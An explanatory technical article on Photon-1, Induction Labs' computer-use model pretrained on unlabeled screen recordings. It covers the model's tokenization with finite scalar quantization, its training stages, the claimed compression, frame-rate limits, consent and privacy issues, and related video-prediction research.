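# Photon-1, Induction Labs' model trained on unlabeled video of people using computers

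## What Photon-1 is and how it was trained

Photon-1 is an AI model that operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Induction Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, announced it in August 2026. The company first trained the model to predict what would appear on the screen next, using about 18 years' worth of screen recordings. The recordings had no written descriptions or record of the clicks and keystrokes behind them. The company then taught the model to click and type, using fewer than 35,000 examples that did include the actions, followed by practice on live software.

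Photon-1 has 106 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but it uses only about 5 billion of them to process any one piece of input. Training on the recordings took roughly 30,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s. Induction Labs reports that Photon-1 did better on a private benchmark of computer tasks than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model that the company estimates took about 27 times as much computation to pretrain. The company calls Photon-1 an "imagination model", meaning one that learns by predicting future video frames in a compressed form.

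Press coverage from the end of August 2026 dated Photon-1's release to the previous week. The release consisted of a technical write-up and a thread on X. Induction Labs did not release the model's weights (the parameter values needed to run it), an API that would let outside programs use it, or a license, and it kept the benchmark private. Every performance figure for Photon-1 is therefore the company's own. Outsiders can check whether the figures are consistent with each other, but they can't rerun the tests.

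### The company

Induction Labs' 2025 homepage described the company as a lab building foundation models (large, general-purpose models) for actions rather than words. Extruct AI's profile of the company lists two co-founders, the chief executive and the chief technology officer. The team says it previously worked at Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, where it scaled up the infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and worked on the Command models. That experience is directly relevant to the last stage of Photon-1's training.

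Y Combinator, the start-up investor, backs Induction Labs. According to VCBacked's funding profile *Induction Labs*, the company had raised $500,000 in total, in a round announced in September 2025. That is very little for a developer of foundation models, and the figure may be out of date. But if an H200 rents for $3 an hour (an assumed price), the 30,000 hours for the main training run would cost $90,000. Salaries, failed experiments, video storage and later training would be extra. The result is interesting largely because a very small company could afford the main run.

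### Computer-use agents

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software the way a person does, by looking at the screen and moving the mouse or pressing keys. This lets it use programs that other software can't control directly, such as an old accounting package or a website with only buttons and forms.

These agents work in a loop. The newsletter issue *TAI #174*, from Towards AI, describes it for Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model. The model receives the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions, then responds with an action, such as a click at a certain point. An ordinary program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the task is complete or something stops it.

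A short task on a computer can take dozens of actions, so small delays and small error rates add up. Induction Labs complained in 2025 that the best systems took up to tens of seconds per action, and it aimed for less than one second. At twenty seconds per action, a task with forty actions takes over thirteen minutes, which is longer than most people would need.

Developers usually build computer-use agents on top of a language model that also accepts images. The model has already learned a great deal from text, including text about software, and developers then train it to use a mouse. Induction Labs instead started Photon-1 with random parameters and trained it on video of people using computers.

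### Why recordings are plentiful and action labels are scarce

An action label is a record of the click, keystroke or other input that produced a change on screen. Labeled examples are useful for training a model to output actions, but they are scarce. Screen recordings are easy to find because people post so many software tutorials and demonstrations. Induction Labs started from an index of 2 billion publicly available videos and kept about 2 million screen recordings. However, these videos show only what was filmed or captured on screen, which usually doesn't include the keys the person pressed.

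A screen recording doesn't always show which keys or mouse buttons a person pressed. When someone renames a file, for example, the name is highlighted, the letters change, and the highlight disappears. The person may have started by pressing F2 or by clicking twice slowly on the name, and finished by pressing Enter or by clicking somewhere else. Many actions are easy to guess, such as a click when a menu opens right under the cursor, but the recording doesn't confirm the guess. A keyboard shortcut can leave no visible trace apart from its effect.

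Text doesn't have this gap, because the words on a web page are both what the writer did and what the page preserves. A language model that learns to predict the next word is therefore learning to do what the writer did, without needing a separate record of the writer's actions. Induction Labs also attributes the success of language models to the text that billions of people produced over four decades of internet use, and says that computer use had no comparable body of data.

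One way to get action labels is to install software that logs people's actions as they work, as Meta did with its own employees. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which draws partly on reporting by The Verge, recounts that Meta told its American staff in April 2026 that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, because its models needed real examples of how people use computers. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition in response. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told one employee that there was no way to opt out on a work laptop. Accounts conflict on whether Meta ever trained a model on the data. The episode suggests that logging can damage employees' goodwill, and few companies have a workforce as large as Meta's to log.

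Another way is to train a model to infer the missing actions in screen recordings, then use its guesses as labels. Standard Intelligence describes this method in *The first fully general computer action model* (2026) and drew on a collection of 11 million hours of recordings for it. Photon-1's pretraining used neither logged nor guessed labels.

In 2025, Induction Labs advertised "the largest dataset of computer interactions ever collected." Photon-1 trained on 575 million frames at one frame per second, or about 160,000 hours, roughly a seventieth of the 11 million hours Standard Intelligence collected. The comparison is a bit unfair, since Induction Labs counts only the video it kept after filtering and Standard Intelligence trained on only a portion of what it had. Still, Photon-1 probably doesn't stand out for the amount of video it trained on.

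### Pretraining, tokens and the network

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of raw data and predicts the next piece. The training program compares the prediction with what came next, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct piece more probable. This repeats over billions of pieces. Nobody has to annotate the data, because the next piece serves as the correct answer.

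The pieces are tokens, discrete units that the model takes in or puts out. For a language model, a token is a word or part of one. For Photon-1, a separate encoder turns each video frame into 960 tokens drawn from a fixed stock of codes. The whole corpus comes to 552 billion tokens, and the model went through it once. That is a lot of data, but modest by the standards of language models: Ling-flash-2.0, a language model that Induction Labs used for comparison in other tests, had 20 trillion tokens of pretraining. (A video token and a word token don't carry the same amount of information, so the ratio is only a rough guide.)

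Photon-1 makes its predictions with a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For each token in a sequence, a transformer calculates how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. After many layers of this, it gives a probability for every possible next token. The tokens don't have to stand for words. In a screen recording, the relevant earlier tokens might belong to a frame from ten seconds ago that showed which file the person had opened. Induction Labs said in 2025 that it was "not afraid to ditch transformers" if it had to for speed, but it kept the transformer for Photon-1.

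The version Induction Labs chose is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Certain layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a selector sends each token to a few of them. Developers don't normally assign subjects to the experts, and any specialization emerges during training. The label 106B-A5B means that the model has 106 billion parameters in total and uses about 5 billion for each token. The computation per token is therefore much closer to that of a 5-billion-parameter model than to that of a 106-billion-parameter one, which saves money in training and every time the model runs. The hardware still has to hold all 106 billion parameters in memory.

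### Policies and world models

Two terms from reinforcement learning, policy and world model, help describe what a model like Photon-1 learns. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a half-finished form, a policy might assign a 70 percent probability to clicking the next empty field and 5 percent to pressing "Submit". A world model predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to a given action. Given the same form and a click on "Submit", it might predict an error message about a missing phone number.

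An agent can be useful with only a policy, but adding a world model lets it consider the consequences of an action before taking it, which matters when the action is hard to undo.

Photon-1's pretraining fits neither definition neatly, because the recordings contain no actions for the model to output, as a policy does, or take as input, as the usual world model does. Photon-1 predicts the next frame from the earlier ones. The next frame depends on both what the person decides to do and how the software responds, so the model needs some grasp of both to predict, for example, that the phone number field is about to fill with digits. Induction Labs holds that the model builds up knowledge of what people do next by making these predictions, and calls that knowledge an implicit policy. The policy is implicit because the model has no means of pressing a key at this stage.

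### Three stages of training

The means of pressing a key came from two further stages.

| Stage | Training material | Where the actions come from | What the stage is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 2 million screen recordings | There are none | Learning to predict what the screen will show next |
| Fine-tuning | Fewer than 35,000 trajectories | Labels in the data | Learning to follow instructions and to output clicks and keystrokes |
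| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts at tasks on virtual machines | The model itself | Making successful behavior more likely |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to teach a task or format. Here the examples were trajectories, each a recording of the screens and actions in one attempt at a task. Induction Labs added special tokens that stand for computer actions, and the trajectories taught the model when to produce them. Imitation alone would tend to reproduce the habits of whoever made the examples, including bad ones. The model then went through reinforcement learning on Linux virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one), where programs checked whether it had completed each task and rewarded it only if it had.

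"Trained only on raw video" accurately describes Photon-1's pretraining but not the finished agent, which also learned from a comparatively small number of action labels and from rewards that depend on a program someone wrote to recognize success. "No text" also needs a small qualification, because screen recordings are full of text in menus, documents and search boxes. The pretrained model received this text as part of the picture, not as the separate stream of words that language models get.

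A model that can only predict frames cannot click on anything, so the version of Photon-1 compared with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the benchmark must already have been trained on labeled actions.

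## How screen recordings become training tokens

Photon-1's transformer works on codes rather than pixels. Before training, Induction Labs had to pick screen recordings out of a huge collection of videos, remove frames in which nothing new happened, and convert each remaining frame into 960 codes. Each step discards information that the model then can't learn from.

### From 2 billion videos to 575 million frames

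Induction Labs kept about one in every thousand of the 2 billion public videos in its index. The filter must have used very little computation on each one. One second of chip time per video would total about 556,000 chip-hours, more than 18 times what the main training run used. The company probably judged most videos by their titles, thumbnails or a few sampled frames. A filter that quick would miss many screen recordings and keep some videos that aren't screen recordings.

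The 2 million recordings yielded 575 million frames, or about 288 frames each. At one frame per second, that is a little under five minutes, a plausible length for a software tutorial. A MarkTechPost article reposted by gmagazine calls the material "computer demonstration video". People who record demonstrations usually know the steps already and cut out their mistakes, while people struggling with a broken spreadsheet rarely publish the attempt. So the corpus probably shows people doing tasks smoothly much more often than recovering from errors, and an agent has to do both. Editing also creates screen changes that no click produced, such as when a presenter cuts from one window to another.

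Tutorials also contain long stretches in which the presenter talks and the screen stays still. At 960 tokens per frame, one still minute would take up 57,600 tokens and teach the model very little. Induction Labs therefore used a keyframe detection model, which picks out the frames worth keeping, to remove redundant ones. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) criticizes earlier video encoders for compressing every input at the same rate, whatever it shows. Photon-1's encoder does this too, and dropping whole frames is a crude way to compensate.

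Keyframe filtering also distorts time. The figure of 18 years comes from counting each of the 575 million kept frames as one second. If the keyframe model removed frames from within recordings, the originals ran longer than that, and two neighboring frames in the training data could be many seconds apart. A model trained on such data would have trouble learning how long a download takes, because the frames showing the wait would have been removed.

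### Rounding numbers into codes

An encoder is a neural network that outputs continuous numbers such as 0.3 or −1.2. Photon-1 learns by assigning a probability to every possible next token, so the tokens must come from a limited set of codes. Quantization converts the continuous numbers into these codes.

Vector quantization had been the usual way to turn images into tokens. The encoder produces a long vector (a list of numbers), and the program replaces it with the closest entry in a codebook, a list of vectors learned during training. Large codebooks work badly because the program ends up choosing the same small share of entries and leaving the rest unused. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler method in *Finite Scalar Quantization*. Their encoder produces a short vector, usually fewer than ten numbers, and the program rounds each number separately to one of a few fixed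 values. Every possible combination of rounded values is a code, so there is no codebook to learn.

Photon-1 uses finite scalar quantization (FSQ) to represent each token as eight numbers, each of which can be −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 or 1. That gives 5⁸, or 390,625, possible codes. FSQ needs no parameters for its codebook, while a learned codebook of the same size, with a typical 512 numbers per entry, would need 200 million.

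To round each number in a vector, the program first applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. It then doubles the result, rounds it to the nearest whole number, and halves it. The table shows these steps for an invented vector.

| Encoder output | Squeezed and doubled | Rounded | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1 | 1/2 |
| −1.2 | −1.67 | −2 | −1 |
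| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.97 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | −0.76 | −1 | −1/2 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 1 | 1/2 |
| −0.2 | −0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| −3.0 | −1.99 | −2 | −1 |

The last column shows the token. The code that Mentzer and colleagues published produces exactly these five values when set to five levels, so Photon-1 probably follows their method closely.

The program gives the token a single number by treating the eight values as digits in base 5. Adding 2 to each entry in the "Rounded" column gives the digits 3, 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, 2, 0. The first digit counts ones, the second fives, the third twenty-fives, and so on, for a total of 41,803. Every possible vector gets its own number from 0 to 390,624.

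Rounding loses information. In the table, 0.3 and 0.8 both become 1/2, and no later step can recover the difference. The encoder has to learn to place its outputs so that important differences remain after rounding.

Training the encoder to do this is difficult because training relies on gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each number would change the error. If the first number in the table rose from 0.58 to 0.59, it would still round to 1, so the error wouldn't change and the gradient would be zero. The gradient is also zero at almost every other value, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the encoder.

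FSQ gets around this with the straight-through estimator, which vector quantization also uses. The program rounds normally when it computes the output, but treats the rounding step as having a slope of 1 when it computes gradients. To do this, it replaces z with z + sg(round(z) − z), where sg ("stop gradient") marks a term that the program treats as a constant when it computes gradients. This expression equals round(z), but its slope with respect to z is 1.

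Suppose the error would fall if the first value in the finished token were lower than 1/2. The estimator passes this signal back to the encoder, which lowers its output slightly from 0.3. The first few adjustments may not change the token, but once the output falls below about 0.255, the value flips from 1/2 to 0. The gradient is strictly wrong because the true function changes in jumps, but it points in a useful direction often enough for training to work.

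In experiments that Mentzer and colleagues ran on small photographs, FSQ used nearly all of a codebook with 16,384 entries, while vector quantization used less than half of its codebook once it had more than 2,048. Photon-1's codebook is about six times the size of the largest for which they recommended settings.

The benefit of such a large stock of codes is less clear. In the same experiments, adding codes kept improving how accurately a decoder could rebuild an existing image. But when a transformer generated new images by predicting codes, quality stopped improving at around 4,096 codes, apparently because larger stocks made the codes harder to predict. Induction Labs may have had a good reason to accept codes that are harder to predict, because a small error that wouldn't matter in a leaf in a generated photograph could change a digit in a spreadsheet.

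Mentzer and colleagues found no evidence that individual codes have fixed meanings, with either FSQ or vector quantization. A code's effect on the picture depended on the other codes around it, so there may not be one code for a button and another for a scroll bar.

### Coding the changes between frames

The reported figures for Photon-1's data fit together well:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
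|---|---|---|
| Information in one token | log₂ 390,625 | about 18.6 bits |
| Size of one frame | 960 × 18.6 bits | about 2.2 KB |
| Length of the corpus in tokens | 575 million × 960 | 552 billion |
| Length of the corpus in time | 575 million seconds | about 18.2 years |
| Size of the whole corpus | 552 billion × 18.6 bits | about 1.3 TB |
| Frames in a 32K-token context | 32,768 ÷ 960 | about 34 |

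The encoded corpus would fit on a laptop with a 2 TB drive. An uncompressed full-HD screenshot takes up 6.2 MB, about 2,800 times as much as one of Photon-1's encoded frames. (The company's choice of screen resolution could make that ratio larger or smaller.)

At about one byte per character, 2.2 KB holds roughly 2,200 characters of plain text. A code editor showing 50 lines of 80 characters can display 4,000. The encoder could still fit them in, because text is predictable enough for ordinary compression software to shrink it to a fraction of its size. But the codes also have to represent the layout, icons, colors and cursor, so a crowded screen would leave very little room to spare.

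Photon-1's encoder eases this problem by taking frames in pairs and encoding the differences between them. If a page of text was already on the screen in the previous frame, the encoder doesn't have to encode it again. Video files save space in a similar way, by storing an occasional complete picture and only the changes in between.

A differential encoder may also capture small things better. MarkTechPost's article leaves out how Induction Labs trained its encoder, but the common method is to train an encoder together with a decoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the frame from the codes. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026), for instance, trained an FSQ encoder with 4,375 codes this way, scoring the rebuilt video frames on pixels, edges and fine detail, among other things. It then froze the encoder and trained a separate model to predict its codes.

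A pixel-based score can easily miss small but important details in a screen recording. A mouse cursor covers around 200 of the 2 million pixels in a full-HD frame, so a decoder could leave it out and its average error would barely rise. But if only the cursor has moved, it is nearly all that a differential encoder has to encode. *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (2026) presents another solution for a model that predicts how a screen will look after a given action. Its training puts extra weight on the patches of the screen that changed.

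The encoder codes frames in pairs, but the reported totals suggest that 960 tokens cover a single frame. If each pair shared 960 tokens, 575 million frames would produce 276 billion tokens, half the reported number. The encoder might compare each frame with the one before it and produce 960 tokens each time, or it might split the video into separate pairs and produce 1,920 tokens for each pair. Both would give the reported total.

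A harder problem arises when the model's context, the tokens it can process at once, starts in the middle of a recording. Photon-1's context in pretraining held about 34 frames. Suppose someone opens a contract and then spends a minute filling in a small form beside it. The codes that captured the contract's text when it first appeared have now dropped out of the context. If the remaining codes describe only changes, the model no longer has access to that text, even though the contract is still on the screen. Induction Labs could avoid this by encoding a complete frame at the start of each training sequence. The codes may also carry more of each frame's content than the word "differential" suggests.

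A context of 34 frames is short for computer work. A task with forty actions would overflow it even at one frame per action, unless Induction Labs lengthened the context in later training. Standard Intelligence, which encodes video far more compactly, reports fitting three and a half minutes of 30-frame-per-second video into the same number of tokens.

### The claim of hundredfold compression

Induction Labs reports that its encoding compresses screens over 100 times better than existing representations from multimodal models and from optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images. The comparison could be in tokens or bytes, and the ratio would be very different for each.

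DeepSeek-OCR is a good test case because its developers designed it to store pages of text in as few tokens as possible. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes an encoder that cuts a 1024 × 1024 image into 4,096 patches and then merges them into 256 tokens. After merging, each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers. If each number uses 16 bits, a common format for running neural networks, the image takes up 524 KB. The same calculation works for the screen model in *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, which uses 512 tokens of 768 numbers.

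| Encoder | Tokens per image | Numbers per token | Size per image | Size compared with Photon-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photon-1 | 960 | 8, with five possible values each | 2.2 KB | 1× |
| DeepSeek-OCR, from Wei and colleagues | 256 | 1,024 | 524 KB | about 235× |
| The model in *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* | 512 | 768 | 786 KB | about 353× |

The claimed hundredfold saving holds in bytes, and would hold against DeepSeek-OCR even if each number took up only 8 bits. But Photon-1 uses more tokens than both models, and almost four times as many as DeepSeek-OCR. Commercial models aren't far from Photon-1's count. According to *VTCBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro uses 1,032 tokens for an 896 × 896 image and Google's open model Gemma 3 uses 256. A hundredfold saving in tokens is impossible against models like these, so Induction Labs must be counting bytes.

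The comparison in bytes somewhat overstates Photon-1's advantage. DeepSeek-OCR's vectors weren't designed to save storage. They exist only while the model reads a page, and the model might work nearly as well if they were rounded heavily. Photon-1's codes don't stay small either, because a transformer expands each token into a long vector before processing it. The computation needed to process a frame and the number of frames that fit in the context both depend mainly on the number of tokens per frame.

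Small codes save storage. At DeepSeek-OCR's size per image, Photon-1's 575 million frames would take up about 300 TB instead of 1.3 TB, which is a lot for a tiny company to store. Using a limited set of codes also lets Photon-1 train the way language models do.

A compression ratio is also hard to interpret without knowing how much information survived. Induction Labs reports that its encoding preserves text, layout and changes on the screen, but MarkTechPost's article gives no accuracy figure. In Wei and colleagues' test of their own encoder, DeepSeek-OCR correctly recovered about 97 percent of a document's text when the text would have needed up to ten times as many tokens as the image, and about 60 percent at twenty times. A similar test of Photon-1's codes, with small fonts and crowded spreadsheets, would be more informative than the hundredfold figure.

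### What one frame per second leaves out

Sampling one frame per second removes a lot of detail before the encoder starts. Most of the cursor's path disappears, leaving one position per second. By default, Windows treats two clicks as a double click only if they come within half a second, so both can easily fall between frames. A practiced user can open a menu and choose an item in under a second, so the menu may never appear in the data. Someone typing 40 words a minute presses more than three keys a second, so several letters would appear at once in the next frame, and any typo the person corrected right away would be missing.

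A higher frame rate would recover some of this. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* infers a user's inputs from a recording at five frames per second. Even at that rate, its developers claim only that it recovers the actions the frames "visually" imply.

No frame rate would reveal an action that changes nothing on the screen, such as copying text with a keyboard shortcut. Standard Intelligence points out that one can't identify the copying until the person pastes the text, and its labeling system looks through minutes of video to connect the two. Photon-1 often couldn't do this because its context is 34 frames long. If the person copied an address and spent a minute finding the right form before pasting it, the screen with the original address could fall outside that context. The model would then have nothing to predict the pasted address from.

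But sampling more frames would greatly increase the token count, because each frame takes 960 tokens. At five frames per second, the same footage would produce about 2.8 trillion tokens, and the context would cover less than seven seconds. At 30 frames per second, it would produce 16.6 trillion tokens, and the context would cover little more than one second. The keyframe model would remove many of the extra frames, but the context would still cover very little time whenever the screen was busy.

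One frame per second seems a reasonable compromise for office work, where the order of the steps matters more than the exact movement of the mouse. To export a document as a PDF, a person opens a menu, picks a format and chooses a folder, and recording at this rate captures most of those steps. The model would learn much less about drawing, dragging a slider or playing a fast game. The frame rate fits Induction Labs' aim, which is for the model to understand what people are trying to do rather than identify every click.

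### Consent, copyright and private information

The videos in Induction Labs' index were publicly available, but the people who posted them didn't necessarily agree to AI training. Even a recording whose maker agreed can show other people's work, such as a film playing in a browser, a stock photograph or a colleague's slides, each of which may have a different copyright owner.

US courts have started to decide when AI training counts as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In 2025, a federal judge ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. If other judges apply the same reasoning to video, how a company obtained its recordings could matter as much as what it did with them. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though, and downloading videos in bulk may break the terms of the sites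 that host them.

Some developers pay for video that people record specifically for training. Memories.ai, a start-up from former Meta researchers, has launched a platform where gig workers film physical tasks from their own point of view to train robots. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the start-up's customers include three leading AI labs.

Collections of user-uploaded recordings can be very valuable. Medal, a service for sharing video game recordings, receives about 2 billion uploads a year. Several AI labs tried to buy the company, and OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million, according to Sources' *A new bet on what comes after LLMs*. That is a thousand times the total funding VCBacked lists for Induction Labs. A start-up with so little funding could hardly have bought such a collection, which helps explain the appeal of public videos.

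Screen recordings also raise a privacy problem that most other videos don't. A tutorial about email may show the presenter's inbox, and a programming video may show a password in a settings file. Messages can pop up from people who don't know the screen is being recorded. Turning the frames into codes doesn't make them anonymous, because an encoder that preserves text as well as Induction Labs reports would also preserve names and passwords.

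Photon-1 made only one pass through its training data, which makes it less likely to have memorized a detail that appeared for a second in one video. It is more likely to have memorized an email address shown in the corner of every video on a popular channel, since that address could have appeared in the data thousands of times. Induction Labs hasn't released the model, so outsiders have little chance of extracting such details, but they also can't check whether it memorized any.

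## How predicting the next frame can teach a model what to do

Induction Labs calls Photon-1's pretraining objective next-latent-token prediction. (A latent is a compressed internal representation of a frame, as opposed to its pixels.) Training tries to lower a number called the loss, which is small when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that really came next. The standard formula is:

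L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(zₙ | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

Here zₙ is the token at position n, N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all positions. A token adds 1 bit to the sum if the model gave the correct code a probability of 1/2, and about 10 bits if the probability was 1/1,000. A model that gave all 390,625 possible codes equal probability would add 18.6 bits per token. During pretraining, the model predicts the next frame without generating its pixels.

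The probability of a whole frame is the product of the probabilities of its 960 tokens, each given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so lowering the loss means raising the probability of the frames that came next. If a menu opens next in 30 percent of the recordings that have looked like this one so far, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving that frame a probability of 30 percent. Putting all the probability on the most likely frame would raise the loss.

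### From frames to an implicit policy

Between one frame and the next, the person does something (or nothing) and the software responds. The probability of a particular next frame is therefore a sum over everything the person might have done:

P(next frame | history) = Σ P(action | history) × P(next frame | history, action)

The first factor is the person's policy, and the second is a world model of the software. At one frame per second, an "action" is everything the person did in that second.

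Suppose that when people close a document and see the prompt "Save changes?", 80 percent click Save, 15 percent click Don't Save and 5 percent click Cancel. Suppose also that saving fails 5 percent of the time because the file is read-only.

| Action | Share of people | What the screen shows next | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | 80% | The document closes | 76% |
| Save | 80% | An error message | 4% |
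| Don't Save | 15% | The document closes | 15% |
| Cancel | 5% | The document stays open | 5% |

A model that predicts this moment well will assign a probability of 91 percent to the document closing, 4 percent to the error and 5 percent to the document staying open. To do this, it has to learn something about what people tend to want when they see the question, and what it learns is the implicit policy.

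The frames don't fully determine the policy, though. In a different population, 40 percent of people might click Save, 55 percent Don't Save and 5 percent Cancel, with saving failing one time in ten. The document would close 91 percent of the time, the error would appear 4 percent of the time, and the document would stay open 5 percent of the time, exactly as before. Telling the two populations apart requires knowing how often saving fails, which a model can't learn from these frames alone. In real recordings, the cursor often shows which button was clicked, because it sits on the button just before the click.

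The same rule of probability also works in the other direction:

P(action | history) = Σ P(next frame | history) × P(action | history, next frame)

This time the sum runs over possible next frames. Pretraining supplies the first factor. The second is the probability that a given action led to a given frame, which is often easy to learn. If the File menu has just opened, for example, the person almost certainly clicked "File". So the model needs labeled examples only to learn which inputs produce the changes it already predicts, not to learn what people do with documents. This is the best explanation of how fewer than 35,000 labeled trajectories could be enough. When Photon-1 runs, it also predicts the next state of the screen first and then the action that leads there.

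### A model of the person and the software together

The term "world model" usually suggests a model of the software alone. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) argue that one should first ask whether a model describes the environment, the agent or the two together.

| Process | What the model takes in | What it predicts | In the "Save changes?" example |
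|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | The history and any future actions | What the agent will observe | Clicking Don't Save closes the document |
| The agent | The history and any future observations | What the agent will do | 80 percent of people click Save |
| The two together | The history only | The actions and observations that will occur | 76 percent click Save and see the document close |

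Raw screen video comes from a person and software acting on each other, so a model trained on it learns about both together. The model learns only the part visible on screen, because the joint process that Baltieri and colleagues define also includes the actions themselves.

A joint model of an agent and its environment can be much simpler than a model of the environment alone. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, an agent either tosses a hidden coin again or leaves it alone, then gets an unreliable reading of which side is up. If the agent could leave the coin alone forever, evidence from the readings would keep accumulating, and a complete model of the environment would need infinitely many states to track every possible degree of confidence. But five states are enough to predict everything the agent and the coin will do together if the agent always tosses again after leaving the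 coin alone once or twice.

The drawback of that simplicity is that the model learns nothing about actions the agent never takes. Baltieri and colleagues mark such actions with a special failure symbol, because the recorded behavior doesn't define what would follow. A neural network has no such symbol and predicts something anyway. If no one in 2 million recordings ever deletes a shared folder while a colleague is editing a file in it, Photon-1 can only predict the result from similar situations. The prediction may be good, since software follows conventions. But recordings of competent people rarely show the mistakes an agent most needs to foresee.

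### VideoWorld's experiments with Go and robots

Work outside Induction Labs supports the idea that unlabeled video can teach a model what to do. *VideoWorld* (Ren, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to predict the next frame in videos of Go games and a simulated robot arm. Their transformers, like Photon-1's, started from random parameters and predicted FSQ tokens.

The Go videos showed 10 million games on a 9 × 9 board, smaller than the usual 19 × 19. To choose a move, the model generated a picture of the board after its turn, and a small separate program read the move from the picture. The plain version, which predicted only video tokens, made legal moves 99.6 percent of the time, although its training data never stated the rules. Legal moves had to obey ko, the rule against immediately repeating a position, which requires knowing more than the current board.

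Playing well was harder, and the plain version chose the best move only 59 percent of the time, as judged by KataGo, a very strong Go program. Ren and colleagues blamed the way video tokens spread a single new stone over many codes, so they added a latent dynamics model, which compresses the changes between a frame and the next few frames into a handful of codes. A decoder then has to rebuild the later frames from the first frame and those codes. The codes can't hold enough information to copy the later frames, so they have to capture what changed. The transformer learns to predict these codes along with the next frame.

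| Player | Learned from | Best move chosen | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer, 300 million parameters | Video | 58.9% | 1998 |
| Plain transformer, 300 million parameters | Written records of moves | 87.2% | 2308 |
| VideoWorld, 300 million parameters | Video and codes for changes | 88.1% | 2317 |
| KataGo, tuned to the human rank of 5-dan | Reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 2253 |

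The gap of 319 Elo points between the two video models means the better one should score about 86 percent against the other. VideoWorld, which learned from pictures, also slightly outperformed the model trained on written moves. It can't have reached this level by memorizing positions, because in its games against the strongest version of KataGo, no position after move 30 had appeared in training.

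The evidence for planning is weaker than the evidence for rules. VideoWorld's codes cover five moves, including the opponent's replies, and the replies it predicted matched KataGo's choice 74 percent of the time. But most of the benefit seems to come from describing the next move compactly. In tests of a 50-million-parameter version, coding only the next change raised accuracy from 44 to 77 percent, and extending the codes to five moves added only 4 points. Replacing the first code with a random one during play cut accuracy from 81 to 42 percent, while replacing the third made almost no difference.

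Looking further ahead helped more with the robot, which had to push blocks, open and close a drawer, and switch lights on and off. The plain video model succeeded at 17 to 24 percent of these tasks, VideoWorld at 56 to 75 percent, and a model trained with the true action labels at 75 to 96 percent. With 30,000 more recordings, VideoWorld reached 73 to 94 percent. A separate network, trained on a small number of action labels, converted VideoWorld's predictions into arm movements.

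These results are encouraging for Photon-1's approach, but the videos were unusually easy to learn from. Every move in Go leaves a visible stone, and the board shows nothing unrelated to the game, whereas an office desktop is much more cluttered.

### Predicting pixels, latents or changes

The form of the prediction matters because a model can lower its loss a great deal by getting better at predicting pictures, but only slightly by getting better at predicting decisions. The choice among Save, Don't Save and Cancel in the example above carries about 0.9 bits of information, while a full frame of Photon-1's tokens can hold about 17,900. Much of a frame is easy to predict and adds few bits to the loss, but if the person scrolls to an unfamiliar photograph, its colors and textures could add thousands.

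Predicting raw pixels makes this worse. In *InternVideo-Next*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hid parts of videos, trained models to fill them in, and tested how well a simple classifier could recognize 400 kinds of human action from what the models had learned. A model trained to reconstruct pixels reached 47.2 percent accuracy. One trained to match the output of an image model that had learned from captioned pictures reached 70.7 percent, and adding pixel reconstruction to that training lowered the score slightly, to 69.8.

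The decoder caused most of the problem. The usual decoder converts the model's predictions to pixels in a single simple step, so the predictions have to look a lot like pixels. When Wang and colleagues used a more capable decoder that could fill in the fine detail itself, the score for the combined training rose to 74.2 percent.

Predicting latents avoids having to predict pixels but has a different weakness. In many such systems, the target latents come from a second network that changes during training, and the two networks can settle on latents that are easy to predict because they leave out information. V-JEPA 2, a latent-prediction model from Meta, did much worse than InternVideo-Next at judging distances in indoor scenes, which Wang and colleagues attribute to this kind of shortcut. To prevent it, they trained the second network first and then froze it. Predicting its frozen latents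 raised their model's accuracy at recognizing fine hand movements from 36.9 to 56.9 percent, but improved recognition of general human actions by only about one point. Accuracy on both tests was two to three points lower when the second network kept changing.

Photon-1 predicts latents, and if Induction Labs froze the encoder before pretraining, as Ren and colleagues did with theirs, the codes couldn't drift toward something easier to predict. But an encoder trained to rebuild pixels would bring back some of the old problem, because the transformer would have to predict codes full of visual detail. Photon-1 also had no captions to learn from, while InternVideo-Next got much of its ability to represent meaning from captioned pictures.

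Coding the changes between frames goes a step further. *VideoWorld 2* (Ren, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary video prediction on a test where a simulated robot must complete five tasks in a row. All three models in the comparison finished their training on the same 22,000 labeled trajectories.

| Pretraining on videos of other robots | Average number of tasks completed in a row |
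|---|---|
| None | 2.36 |
| Predicting ordinary video tokens | 2.46 |
| Predicting codes for changes | 2.88 |

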